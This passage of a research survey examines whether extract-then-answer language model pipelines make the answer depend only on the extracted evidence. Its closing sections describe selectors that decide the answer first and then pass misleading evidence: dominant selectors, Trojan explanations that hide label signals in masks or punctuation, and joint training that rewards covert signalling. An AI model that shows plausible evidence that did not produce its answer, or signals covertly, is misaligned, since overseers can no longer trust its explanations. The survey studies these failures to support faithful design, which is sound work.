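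Creswell and Shanahan removed the facts from ProofWriter problems but kept the rules, which makes a valid trace impossible. Their system scored 29.5 percent, against 61.2 and 53.4 percent for the baselines. The baselines' scores barely changed without the facts, so they evidently did not need them. Creswell and Shanahan suggest that one baseline looks for a rule whose "then" part matches the question.

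Their own system may do something similar. They report that it returned "Unknown" in 69.7 percent of cases. If that figure and the 29.5 percent describe the same runs, the system answered in 30.3 percent of cases and was right in nearly all of them, whereas guessing between true and false would have been right in half, so the rules must have kept some information about the answer. The trace about Erin suggests how this could happen. The selector passes on a rule that matches the question, the inference module writes out the "then" part as though the rule's conditions held, and the halter accepts the result. The system would then have reached the right answer through a trace that could not be valid on up to three problems in ten.

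Neither experiment tests for a dominant selector. Replacing the report with another bridge's removes both the press notice and sentences 7 and 15, so the pipeline would fail whether or not the selector took its answer from the notice. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter would have to change the notice and leave sentences 7 and 15 in place.

Creswell and Shanahan trained each component separately and never on the whole pipeline's accuracy, so the stages had no joint training in which to develop a private code. But the selector's training may still have taught it to anticipate answers. Its targets came from proofs that people had built for the correct option, and its input on EntailmentBankQA included all the options. Working out the correct option first would help the selector reproduce those targets.

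Final accuracy doesn't show whether a system reasons only from the facts it was given. A baseline that wrote proofs freely, but used the same halter and search as selection-inference, scored 76.2 percent on the EntailmentBankQA questions with distracting facts, against 72.9 percent for selection-inference. It also made up facts in 40 percent of those problems.

### Where the question comes back

Creswell and Shanahan compare their design with several others and claim that theirs is the only one in which the answer does not depend directly on the question. We can check how far this holds by looking at the inputs to each call.

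| Call | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Selector | the source, earlier inferences and the question, with the answer options on EntailmentBankQA | labels of statements |
| Inference module | the selected statements | one inference |
| Halter on EntailmentBankQA, deciding whether to stop | the latest inference and the question | yes or no |
| Halter on EntailmentBankQA, choosing the answer | the latest inference and the answer options | one option |
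| Halter on ProofWriter | the latest inference and the question | true, false or unknown |
| Value function | the source, the question and the trace so far | a score |

The claim is false as stated on ProofWriter, because the call that returns the answer has the question in its prompt. Creswell and Shanahan defend this by pointing out that the dataset contains the negation of every statement it asks about, so a model that saw only the question would be right half the time. This defense won't carry over to questions outside ProofWriter. A model that sees only "Why did the council close the bridge in March?" and four options can guess correctly more than a quarter of the time.

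On EntailmentBankQA the claim holds in a narrower form. The call that picks the option receives neither the question nor the source, but it does receive the options, which are part of a multiple-choice question. Creswell and Shanahan also fine-tuned the model behind this call to return the right option. The model may therefore have learned which options tend to look right, although the test with swapped facts suggests that this didn't help much.

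The search also weakens the isolation of the inference module. Suppose that, given sentences 7 and 15, the module outputs "The code required closure" nine times in ten and "The council closed the bridge because of rust" once in ten. The value function, which takes the whole report and the question as input, may score the second inference higher because it answers the question more directly. The reader then gets an inference that the module rarely draws from those sentences. This is the problem of rerunning an isolated call until a call that has read the source accepts the result. If the module always produced the same inference for a given selection, the search could only affect which selections survive.

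The remaining guarantee is that, without search, the inference module never receives the question, so it can't bend a conclusion toward the answer unless the selected statements lead it there. This rules out a shortcut that Creswell and Shanahan found in EntailmentWriter, one of their baselines. On ProofWriter, EntailmentWriter often wrote a final inference that helped to answer the question but didn't follow from the statements it had just selected. The question can still influence which statements the inference module receives, when the loop stops and which trace the search selects.

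### Faithful as valid

*Faithful Reasoning* defines a system's reasoning as faithful if its "underlying computations mirror standard definitions of logical validity". This definition differs from both information-flow faithfulness and Jacovi and Goldberg's sense of the word. It is also stricter than the sense used in text generation, since a source can support an output without logically implying it.

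A reasoning trace can be valid but unfaithful, or invalid but faithful. If a dominant selector assembles a flawless proof for an answer it has already chosen, the trace is valid but misleads the reader. The trace about Erin is invalid, but it may accurately record a system that applied the wrong rule. For debugging, the invalid trace would be more useful than the flawless one. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes faithfulness and validity as separate targets for evaluating reasoning traces, and these cases are a good reason to keep them separate.

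The calls mirror the definition only in their order, which is to select premises, draw an inference, and add it to the list. What happens inside each call is as opaque as before, and the definition doesn't describe it.

### Larger models and later systems

Creswell and Shanahan tested only models that were small by 2022 standards, which leaves open whether the loop helps stronger ones. Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *LAMBADA*, ran it on PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights. The selector had more trouble in later rounds, as the growing list gave it more combinations to choose from. The loop also repeated conclusions. Among the five-step ProofWriter puzzles where it wrongly returned "unknown", only 29 percent had no repeated conclusions, and in 7 percent all five conclusions were identical.

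Kazemi and colleagues examined 50 puzzles that chain-of-thought prompting had answered correctly and found that the written proof was right in only 28 percent of them. They conclude that modular systems are "impervious" to spurious correlations between the input and the right label. This seems too strong for Selection-Inference, because its selector receives both the statements and the question, so such a correlation could influence which statements it selects. The 29.5 percent score on puzzles without facts suggests that this can happen.

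By 2025 the accuracy advantage had mostly disappeared. *LogicTree* (He and Roy, 2025) reran Selection-Inference on five logic datasets and checked the proofs by hand. With GPT-4o-mini, Selection-Inference produced a correct proof for 55.8 percent of problems, against 51.2 percent for chain-of-thought prompting. It fell slightly behind with the stronger GPT-4o (70.4 against 72.0 percent) and with Llama 3.3 70B (70.6 against 73.6 percent). He and Roy blame failed and repeated inferences, as Kazemi and colleagues had.

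LogicTree, their replacement, reached 95.6 percent with GPT-4o. Its selector starts from one fact and picks the rules whose conditions that fact at least partly meets. Ordinary code ranks facts and rules by the words they share with the statement to prove, and a separate model call compares each new conclusion with that statement. As He and Roy describe it, the selector's task doesn't involve the question, which leaves it far less room to settle the answer in advance. However, somebody must supply the source as separate facts and rules, and a document such as an engineers' report on a footbridge isn't written that way.

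Other recent pipelines include the question in the final call. In *Distilling Reasoning Without Knowledge* (2026), the last stage combines the extracted facts with a plan and the original question. A prompt in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) gives the answering call the question, the options and a set of subanswers, and instructs it to use only the subanswers. Such an instruction is a much weaker safeguard than leaving the question out, because no one can tell from the output whether the model followed it.

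Other researchers have worked on the part that Creswell and Shanahan had to assume. *VeryTrace* (2026) uses almost the same condition for a connected trace, requiring each premise to be an initial fact, an assumption from the context or an earlier claim, but it adds software that checks the steps. *VeriCoT* (2025) uses a model to translate each step of a chain of thought into a logical formula. When earlier statements neither imply nor contradict the step, the model looks in the context or in common sense for missing premises, such as "a father is a parent". Because the model adds these premises after the step, they show how the step could be justified, which may not be how the model came to write it.

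*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step while the model is still reasoning. The model must state the premises, any background assumptions and the conclusion. Another call translates these into logic, and an automated solver tests whether the premises could be true and the conclusion false, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. In Erin's case, the test would find that she could be rough and green but neither smart nor white. The system also checks that premises come from the source and not from the question. When a step scores too low, the model tries again with a short description of what went wrong.

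The check works better on some datasets than on others. For Gemini 2.5, the share of steps that failed it dropped from 75.63 to 27.79 percent on FOLIO, a set of logic problems in natural language, but rose from 63.07 to 68.56 percent on LogiQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday arguments. The solver also checks only the translation, so an error by the translating model can make a bad step pass or a good one fail. Steps that the solver can neither prove nor refute receive partial credit, so whether some of them pass depends on the threshold.

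LogicTrack gains these checks but loses the isolation that Selection-Inference had. The model that writes each step receives all the premises, the question and every earlier step. It could choose "true" at the start and then search, with the solver's help, for a proof that passes. The solver would certify that proof just as it would certify one the model found before reaching an answer.

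## Which extract-then-answer designs keep the guarantee, and what does it cost?

An extract-then-answer design keeps information-flow faithfulness if the call that writes the answer receives the selected evidence and no other part of the source. Several recent systems guarantee exact quotations but don't meet this condition, because a single call with the full source in its prompt writes both the quotation and the answer. Designs that meet the condition are usually less accurate than a single call, with losses ranging from about 1 percentage point on simple reading questions to more than 60 in one experiment on mathematics problems. Showing the later calls the source again to try to recover accuracy gives up the guarantee.

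### Cutting words out and writing words in

In FRESH, the classifier receives the extracted snippet and, where the task has one, a question. Jain and colleagues trained its models separately because joint training, as in Lei and colleagues' system, was unstable and tended to produce a selector that kept either the whole text or none of it. Separate training also prevents the extractor from adjusting its choices to whatever the classifier finds easy to decode. But the classifier does learn from the extractor's snippets, and those come from the scores of a support model that has already learned to predict the label from the full text. If the choice of words gives away the support model's decision, the classifier can learn to use that signal. (The next section describes a test of whether FRESH's masks do this.)

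The extractor keeps either the highest-scoring words wherever they occur or the highest-scoring unbroken passage. Scattered words can reverse the meaning of the source. An extractor might reduce "The contractors had not replaced the hangers" to "contractors replaced hangers", even though every word it kept comes from the source.

Jain and colleagues tested how well people could do the tasks using only the snippets. On film reviews, people identified the sentiment 92 percent of the time from an unbroken FRESH snippet, against 84 percent from a random passage of the same length. On MultiRC, where the task is to judge whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true, they were right 69 percent of the time with FRESH snippets, 65 percent with random ones and 87 percent with passages that people had chosen. The MultiRC snippets therefore helped readers little more than random ones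 did, yet FRESH's classifier scored almost as well on them as a classifier that read the full text. Either FRESH's classifier used something in the snippets that readers did not, or the full-text classifier was not using the evidence well.

Even an unbroken passage can be hard to understand on its own. Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues (2022), in *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers*, give the example of a question about who revived Eshmun, a figure in Phoenician myth. The key sentence calls her only "the grieving goddess", and her name, Astarte, is in an earlier sentence. Their method, markup-and-mask, adds the missing context before selecting anything. It has three steps:

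1. A markup call rewrites the passage one sentence at a time, without the question, and inserts in square brackets whatever a sentence needs to stand alone, as in "The grieving goddess [Astarte] revived Eshmun".
2. A selection call receives the question and the marked-up passage, and writes out one span of it as the rationale.
3. An answering call receives the question and the rationale, and returns the answer without the passage.

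The markup call never receives the question, so it can't slant its insertions toward a preferred answer. The insertions can still be wrong, and they may bring in information from other sentences, so a rationale that looks like one sentence may contain facts from several. The brackets do show which words the model added.

Markup-and-mask doesn't enforce copying at any step. The markup left the original words intact in about 96 percent of sentences, but only 73 percent of the long passages in QuoRef, one of the two test sets, were marked up without any errors. Most of the errors were small, such as a missing full stop. The selection call generates its rationale as free text, which exactly matched a span of the marked-up passage in 92.3 percent of cases in QuoRef and 90.6 percent in SQuAD, a set of simpler reading questions.

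The answering call receives only the question and the rationale, so information-flow faithfulness holds even if the rationale is not an accurate copy. In the footbridge pipeline, it would hold even if the selector itself answered the question by writing "The council closed the bridge because of rust".

Eisenstein and colleagues trained the selection call on evidence chosen by a procedure that used the known answer. They prompted a large model, PaLM, to write rationales and showed it worked examples. To build each example, they found all the sentences that contained the known answer and chose the one most similar to the question. They then kept only the rationales from which PaLM could get an approximately correct answer.

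### Copying that code enforces

Language models often misquote when a prompt asks them to copy. In *SafePassage*, Barrow, Patel and colleagues (2025) had nine models extract dates, judges and other details from Canadian refugee decisions, along with the passage that supported each one. Even for the best models, 5 to 10 percent of the passages did not match the document exactly. The models corrected scanning errors and spelling, dropped or added phrases, and sometimes translated words. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Signé, Boughanem and colleagues (2026) found that, on one medical dataset, only 37.1 percent of the passages that a Mistral model put in quotation brackets appeared in the source.

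Signé and colleagues prevent this with constrained decoding, in which code limits the tokens a model can produce next. A language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary a score and samples from the resulting probabilities. After their model writes an opening bracket, the code finds the tokens that would continue an exact run of text from the source and sets the scores of all others to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. The closing bracket is always allowed. If a model had written "[rust had removed" while answering from the footbridge report, it could only continue with "14 percent" or close the bracket.

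With this constraint, between 98.1 and 100 percent of quotations were exact, depending on the model and dataset. The few failures seem to have happened when the model produced the bracket and the next letter as a single token, so the code didn't switch into copying mode. The method was also slower, taking 6.0 to 6.6 seconds per answer on the medical dataset with long contexts, compared with 1.6 to 2.5 seconds without the constraint. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) uses a similar constraint to make the model follow each claim with a document identifier and an exact snippet.

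Barrow and colleagues allow the model to misquote the document and use code to correct the quotation. The code finds the passage that best matches the model's version, character by character, and calculates the share of aligned characters that match. In their example, the model wrote "date of hearing January 17, 2012" where the document has "date(s) of hearing january 17, 2012". Of the 35 aligned positions, 31 match, for a score of about 0.89. The system rejects matches scoring below 0.6. A separate scoring model then judges whether the document's own wording supports the extracted value. The best scorer caught 85.7 percent of the unsupported extractions, and 92.8 percent of the extractions it flagged were unsupported.

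The scorer works from the document's version of a sentence, not the model's copy, which limits the harm from a low threshold. If a model copied sentence 15 of the bridge report but changed "10 percent" to "20 percent", 95 of its 96 characters would still match, for a score of 0.99, but the scorer would still use "10 percent".

None of these three systems isolates the answerer, because the call that writes the answer also writes the quotation and has the full source in its prompt. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, snippets follow claims, and in Barrow and colleagues' printed example, the date comes before the passage that supports it. A language model writes from left to right, so the quoted passage can't have influenced a value written before it.

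A designer could get both properties by enforcing copying in the selector and passing only the copied text to a separate answerer. Selection-inference with labels works this way. So do models that only delete text, which can't misquote because they never write any. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) compares language models that must return exact spans with smaller models that score the sentences or words of a passage and drop the irrelevant ones.

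### The designs side by side

The table is for code that meets the isolation conditions described earlier, such as separate contexts and no shared memory. "Source" means the document, and the question counts as given.

| Design | Does the answerer see the question? | Can the selector write its own words? | Does code enforce copying? | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRESH | Yes, where the task has one | No | Yes, since the extractor only deletes | The source affects the answer only through the snippet, and every word of the snippet is in the source |
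| Sentence labels that code replaces with the sentences, then a separate answerer | Depends on the design | No | Yes | The source affects the answer only through the chosen sentences, which are exact copies |
| Markup-and-mask | Yes | Yes, in the brackets and sometimes elsewhere | No | The source affects the answer only through the rationale |
| Free-form extraction or summary, then a separate answerer | Usually | Yes | No | The source affects the answer only through the summary, which may contain anything |
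| Quotations by constrained decoding, in the same call as the answer | Yes | Only outside the quotations | Yes, once the model opens a quotation | The quoted words occur in the source |
| Quotations by alignment, in the same call as the answer | It receives a list of fields to fill in | Yes | Afterwards and approximately | A similar passage occurs in the source |
| Evidence and answer in one ordinary call | Yes | Yes | No | Nothing |

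### Where the words come from and why the system chose them

Enforced copying guarantees that the extracted string occurs in the document, but it doesn't show why the selector chose that string, because very different computations can select the same one.

The dominant selector that took answer B from the press notice passes on sentences 7 and 15, the same ones as a selector that picked them for their content. Even the strictest check of the passed text against the source therefore cannot distinguish the two selectors.

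Signé and colleagues claim a hard guarantee of what they call extractive faithfulness, but they acknowledge that the language model still selects which span to extract.

Short quotations prove even less. Their system lets the model open and close a quotation at any point, so a quotation may be a single word. An answer such as "The council closed the bridge because of [rust]" would pass the check because "rust" occurs in sentence 7, even though the causal claim is outside the brackets, where the model writes freely. A quotation can also start mid-sentence. From "The inspectors denied that rust had caused the closure", a model could quote "rust had caused the closure" exactly. Passing on whole sentences prevents this, though a sentence can still mislead without the sentences around it.

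Exact copying is still useful because it stops the selector from inventing facts and lets readers find the quotation in the original and read the text around it. Eisenstein and colleagues measured a benefit of this sort by asking people to judge, with the full passage in front of them, whether a system's answers to QuoRef questions were correct. The median time for a set of five questions was 322 seconds without a rationale. Highlighted rationales saved about 21 seconds, and rationales with markup saved about 36. People's judgments were also somewhat more accurate with a rationale.

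### What isolation costs in reading tasks

Isolation lowers performance only slightly when the answer depends on a short stretch of text and the selector finds it. FRESH's best variants had F1 scores close to those of classifiers that read the full text, with 0.94 against 0.95 on film reviews, 0.67 against 0.68 on MultiRC and 0.91 against 0.94 on news topics. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many cases of a class the model finds with how often it is right when it names that class. The loss was largest on sentiment in single sentences, at 0.81 against 0.90. Those sentences average 17 words and FRESH kept a fifth of the words, so the classifier received only three or four.

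The loss in accuracy differs more sharply between the two datasets in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. On SQuAD, a model that read the whole passage gave exactly the right answer 83.2 percent of the time, and the pipeline did so 82.2 percent of the time, with or without markup. On QuoRef, where questions often depend on working out who a pronoun or description refers to, accuracy was 80.4 percent with the whole passage, 68.2 percent with markup-and-mask and 51.9 percent with selection without markup. Markup closed more than half of the gap between selection alone and the whole passage.

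The most common cause of wrong answers on both datasets was a rationale that didn't contain the answer. One question asks in which country a musician's troupe won a gold medal. The selected sentence mentions the medal, but the country is elsewhere in the passage, and the design allows only one unbroken span. When the rationale lacked a needed detail, the answerer often made it up. By an automatic test of whether one text implies another, the rationale implied the pipeline's answer in 81 percent of SQuAD cases but only 64 percent of QuoRef cases. The test must have been wrong in some of the other cases, but many QuoRef answers probably came from something other than the stated evidence, even though isolation was intact.

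*KEEP-Bench* (2026) measured accuracy on 200 questions, which was 94.0 percent with the original context, 96.0 percent with a compressed context that kept the required evidence, and 11.5 percent with a compressed context that had lost some of it. The experiment included only questions for which at least one compressor kept the evidence, so these numbers don't measure how often compression fails. They do suggest that shortening the context doesn't reduce accuracy by itself. We would expect the drop when evidence is missing from the data processing inequality.

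Letting the selector write in its own words doesn't seem to reduce the loss of accuracy. *S2G-RAG* (2026) compares ways of condensing retrieved documents for the same answering model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. With summaries written by a language model, 36.9 percent of answers matched the reference exactly. The figure was 34.9 percent with a compressor trained to write abstracts and 41.4 percent with a version of it that extracts sentences, although that version also kept more text. The most accurate method was an extractor that points to sentences, which enforces copying. It kept about 35 percent of the words, compared with 38 percent for the language model's summaries.

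### What isolation costs in mathematics

The largest measured penalties come from pipelines that reason in several steps. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 21 openly available models with 1 to 24 billion weights on 200 problems each from GSM-Hard, a harder version of a set of school word problems, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Their main pipeline has four calls. The first lists the quantities and the question, the middle two set up and solve the problem, and the last returns the answer in a fixed format.

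Every pipeline ran in two versions with the same model, prompts and output limit. In the strict version, the first call receives the problem and each later call receives only the previous call's output. In the re-grounded version, each later call also receives the original problem. The "decomposition tax" is the re-grounded version's accuracy minus the strict version's accuracy.

The largest accuracy loss in the main set of tests was for Google's open model gemma-3-12B on MATH-500. The strict pipeline solved 30 of 200 problems (15.0 percent), the re-grounded pipeline 111 (55.5 percent), and a single call 159 (79.5 percent). This was an extreme case, but losses were common. Of 118 tests on the two datasets, 70 remained statistically significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false positives, and 54 after a stricter one.

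The tax depended heavily on what one call told the next. Bu and colleagues call an instruction condensing if it asks only for the numerical quantities and what the problem asks for, and preserving if it also asks for the relationships between the quantities or for a restatement of the problem. Pipelines with a condensing instruction paid 15.2 points on average, and pipelines with a preserving one paid 3.9. In those pipelines the condensing calls also wrote lists while the preserving calls wrote prose, so Bu and colleagues separated the two factors in a further experiment. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, the tax in points was:

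| | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Condensing | 11.5 | 36.5 |

A problem might state that one train leaves an hour after another and travels 20 kilometers per hour faster. A list containing only "1 hour" and "20 km/h" omits how these numbers relate the two trains. Adding "every relationship stated between them" to the instruction for the list reduced the accuracy loss for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of four on GSM-Hard.

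Re-grounding makes the prompt longer, and the extra length alone might have helped. To check this, Bu and colleagues replaced the repeated problem with a placebo of the same layout and word count, with blanks in place of all but at most one word. The placebo added at least 60 percent as many tokens as the repeated problem did. On GSM-Hard, it changed the three tested models' accuracy by −1.0, −0.5 and −1.0 points, so the extra length didn't help. They didn't run the placebo on MATH-500, where the original accuracy losses were larger. They also found that repeating half of the problem recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, which makes sense because one missing condition can make a math problem unsolvable.

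These results may not carry over directly to document question answering. In the strict pipelines, later calls receive only the latest message, and they get the question only as the first call wrote it down. The measured loss therefore also includes the effect of not having the earlier messages. An answerer that receives two sentences and the original question is better off, which may be one reason Eisenstein and colleagues' loss on SQuAD was only 1 point.

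The tested models are also much smaller than the leading commercial systems, so we can't tell from these results how much accuracy a frontier model would lose to isolation. Newer models in the same size range still lost accuracy. For example, gemma-4-12B solved 86.5 percent of MATH-500 problems in a single call but lost 37.0 points to isolation. The three newest models together lost 23.2 points, compared with 33.8 for three of their predecessors.

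There is less evidence outside mathematics. Bu and colleagues compared two models on a task about the last letters of words, and the loss of accuracy was smaller than in mathematics in all four comparisons. They also report figures from *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), which tested a Claude model from Anthropic on four question-answering tasks. Accuracy was 86.0 percent with chain-of-thought prompting, 85.6 percent when the model answered subquestions within one context, and 81.8 percent when it answered each subquestion in a separate context. Separate contexts also produced more faithful reasoning in the experiments with biased prompts. One problem was that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without the original context.

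### What re-grounding gives back and gives up

Re-grounding recovers accuracy by restoring the direct path from the source to the answer, which removes the conditional independence that isolation had secured. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, at least 81 of 200 problems went from wrong to right when the later calls could read the problem. Those solutions depended on something the strict pipeline's messages did not contain, so a reader would be mistaken to treat the first call's list as the basis for those answers.

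A fully re-grounded pipeline usually has neither information-flow faithfulness nor the best accuracy. Across 444 comparisons, re-grounded pipelines scored 7.0 points lower than a single call on average. Where a single call beat the strict pipeline by more than 5 points, re-grounding typically recovered 63 percent of the difference. The messages in a fully re-grounded pipeline are much like a chain of thought as evidence of how the answer was produced.

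Re-grounding a single call is more economical, but Bu and colleagues found that it matters which call is re-grounded. In one pipeline, a call condenses the problem and the next call solves it. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, showing the problem to the solving call recovered 23.5 of the 25.0 points that re-grounding every call would have. Showing it to the condensing call instead slightly lowered accuracy, both for this model and for the six others they tested on MATH-500. The condensing call still had to write a condensed message, so seeing the problem there didn't help the solver.

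The calls after the solver remain isolated, so the answer still depends on the problem only through the solver's output. But that output contains the worked solution, so the guarantee holds only formally. In the footbridge case, the equivalent would be giving the answerer the full report and isolating only the call that prints "B" on the resident's screen.

A better first step is to improve the passed text. When the passed list kept the relationships, gemma-3-12B's tax fell from 36.5 to 7.0 points, and the later calls were still isolated. A lower tax only means that re-grounding adds less, but here the reason is probably that the strict pipeline improved. Copying whole sentences should also preserve the relationships that each sentence states, although Bu and colleagues did not test this.

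A call that reads the full source can also be used to check the answer without writing it. Eisenstein and colleagues ran a single-call model beside their pipeline and compared the answers. On QuoRef the two agreed on 74.2 percent of the questions, and the agreed answers were exactly right 88.0 percent of the time. On the other questions, the single-call model was right 58.3 percent of the time. A system could show an answer only when the two agree. If the program reran the answerer until they agreed, the full source would be helping to choose the answer, as described earlier. But if the answerer runs once and always picks its most probable token, the comparison can only withhold an answer. Any answer the resident sees would come from the isolated call working from the rationale, and only the decision to show it would depend on the rest of the report. About a quarter of the QuoRef questions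 would go unanswered. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that filtering by the single-call model's own confidence gave a better balance of coverage and accuracy on that dataset, so the reason to prefer the agreement check would be that each answer comes with a rationale.

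## Can the selecting stage settle the answer before it passes on any evidence?

Even when the two stages are isolated, the selector can work out the answer first and then pass on evidence that will lead the answerer to it. Training the stages together can make the problem worse, because the best-scoring strategy may be for the selector to classify the source and signal the result with a single word or pixel.

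Papers on rationales still sometimes assume that the selecting stage cannot settle the answer. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes a classifier that uses only the selected words, "thus ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification". *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (Storek, Subbiah and McKeown, 2023) makes a weaker claim. It says this architecture guarantees that the prediction relies only on the rationale, but not that the rationale contains a plausible explanation. The weaker claim is right, and a simple construction shows why the stronger one fails.

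### A decision inside the selector

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) shows how to build a system that does this from any opaque classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative. A selector runs the classifier internally, then passes on the first word of the review if the label is positive and the first two words if it is negative. A second classifier is trained to reproduce the label from whatever it receives, so it only has to count the words. The new system gives the same labels as the original classifier, and its final stage never receives the rest of the review.

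Anyone who read this selector's code would notice the rule about one word or two. But an engineer could train a single neural network to imitate both the internal classifier and the rule, and that network would look like any other trained selector. Almost any opaque classifier can therefore be turned into a selector and a predictor that satisfy isolation, without becoming any easier to understand.

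Jacovi and Goldberg call this pattern predict-select-predict. Let *A* be the answer the selector reaches before it chooses evidence. The causal graph then has arrows from the source *X* to *A*, from both *X* and *A* to the passed text *Z*, and from *Z* to the final answer *Y*. Neither *X* nor *A* has an arrow to *Y*, so information-flow faithfulness still holds. If the footbridge selector had taken option B from the press notice, the answerer would only have recovered *A* from the two sentences it received.

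### Trojan explanations

When the answerer recovers *A* from something a reader would overlook, the evidence is a Trojan explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe three kinds:

- **Highlight signal.** The pattern of selected positions gives away the label. For example, the selector might keep words near the beginning of a text for one class and near the end for another, so that it doesn't matter what the words mean.
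- **Arbitrary token mapping.** Some tokens stand for labels in a way that a reader would find arbitrary, such as commas for one class and full stops for another, or the number of capital letters.
- **Default class.** The selector passes recognizable evidence for every class but one, and the predictor returns the remaining class when it finds no such evidence. In the footbridge pipeline, the answerer might return D, the ownership dispute, whenever the passed text mentions no flood, rust or paint.

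These signals can develop even when the training data contain no misleading patterns. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that training a selector and predictor together can create a correlation between the selected text and the label that was absent from the original data. Suppose that commas are equally common in positive and negative reviews, but the selector passes on a comma only when it has classified the review as positive. A comma in the selected text then predicts a positive review, and the predictor learns to rely on it.

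Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether existing systems' highlights contain such signals by training a classifier to predict each system's decision from the mask alone. For the footbridge report, the classifier would receive 20 digits, with ones in positions 7 and 15, and no words. They tested Lei and colleagues' system, a 2019 successor by Bastings and colleagues, and FRESH. The table gives the percentage of each system's decisions that the classifier predicted correctly.

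| System | Sentiment of single sentences (SST-2) | News topics (AG News) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Lei and colleagues | 59.7 | 41.4 |
| Bastings and colleagues | 62.8 | 42.4 |
| FRESH | 52.22 | 35.35 |

Training FRESH's extractor and classifier separately did not remove the signal from its masks. The masks were nearly useless for predicting the decision on SST-2, but on AG News they predicted it about 10 points better than guessing. On a set of texts with 20 topics, they were right 11.11 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing. The largest gap was for Lei and colleagues' system on longer film reviews, where the masks predicted the decision 69.11 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

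In another test, the classifier received only the length of the highlighted text and counts of features such as commas, dashes, brackets and capital letters. It predicted the systems' decisions better than a classifier given the same information about the full text. On AG News, the score rose from 41.39 percent with the full text to 46.83 percent with Lei and colleagues' highlights. For FRESH, the improvement was only 1.2 to 3.6 points, depending on the dataset.

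Jacovi and Goldberg concede that their results do not prove that any predictor uses these signals, only that "there is no guarantee that it doesn't". A mask might also predict a decision for innocent reasons. It has one digit per word, so it reveals the length of the text, and articles on some topics may run longer than others. Writers may tend to put certain kinds of evidence in certain places. If a system gives some answers more often than others, a classifier can beat random guessing by always predicting the most common one. An experimenter would learn more by changing the mask while keeping the text's meaning the same, and checking whether the predictor's answer changes.

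### The dominant selector

A selector can also control the answer without a hidden code, by passing on text whose ordinary meaning supports its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the dominant selector with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The system wrongly classifies the review as negative and highlights "disappointed".

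In this story, "Iran" predicts negative reviews in the training data better than "disappointed" does, because people also write "not disappointed". But the selector has learned to imitate highlights that people chose, and people avoid giving "Iran" as their reason because it looks prejudiced. So the selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes on "disappointed". If the review had been about Hawaii, the system would have classified it as positive.

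The predictor follows the selector's classification because the selector determines which reviews the word comes from. Suppose "disappointed" appears in 1,000 reviews, 600 of them negative. A predictor that received the word from all 1,000 could be only 60 percent confident in a negative label. Now suppose the selector passes on "disappointed" only when it has already classified the review as negative, and that 95 percent of those classifications are correct. The predictor then learns to be 95 percent confident in a negative label when it receives the word.

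A reader of this highlight would correctly take "disappointed" as a sign of a negative review, but would wrongly think the word had decided the label. They would probably conclude that the system had overinterpreted one word, when it had in fact learned to predict negative reviews from a film's country. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this as an incentive for the model to lie, though the model needn't intend to deceive. Training rewards it for the right label and for a highlight that resembles a human one, and it can earn both rewards even if the highlighted words weren't the reason for the label.

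A plausible highlight is poor evidence that the selector left the decision to the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg compare two fictional systems that both classify a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive. The first highlights only the word "nice". This highlight is easy to understand, but the selector must have weighed the complaints against the praise to choose it, leaving the predictor nothing to decide. The second highlights a selection that summarizes the review, so its predictor has to decide from the evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this division of work much easier to understand. However, a selector can also settle the answer before choosing a longer highlight.

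### Why joint training can reward signalling

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that the usual way of training a selector and predictor together can favor signalling over honest selection. For each training example, the two models earn a score:

log *p*(*y* | *z*) − λ · (number of pieces passed)

The first term measures how confident the predictor is in the right answer *y* when it receives the passed text *z*. It is zero if the predictor is certain of *y* and negative otherwise. The second term keeps the evidence short by subtracting a positive penalty λ for each piece. Training adjusts both models to maximize the average score.

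Suppose an engineer trains the footbridge pipeline this way on thousands of 20-sentence reports, each with a four-option question. Suppose also that the layout shows each passed sentence's original position in the report. An honest selector passes sentences 7 and 15 to the answerer. If these lead the answerer to give B a probability of 1, the score is 0 − 2λ.

A signalling selector works out that the answer is B and passes on only sentence 2, whatever it contains, because the two stages have learned that sentences 1, 2, 3 and 4 stand for A, B, C and D. The answerer is just as certain, and the score is 0 − λ. Signalling therefore scores higher for any positive λ. The resident would see "B" above a sentence such as "The bridge opened in 1962". The stages could score slightly higher still by letting an empty message stand for one of the four options.

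The best selector passes on at most one piece of the input if three conditions hold: the input fully determines the right answer, there are no more possible answers than pieces, and the penalty rises with every extra piece. The proof works by counting the available signals. With 20 sentences, there are 21 ways to pass on at most one, and four possible answers need only four signals. Passing on more would add to the penalty without helping to identify the answer.

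When the input leaves the answer uncertain, the selector can signal a probability for each answer rather than a single answer. There are 211 ways to pass on at most two of 20 sentences, and each choice of sentences could stand for different probabilities, such as 70 percent B and 30 percent A.

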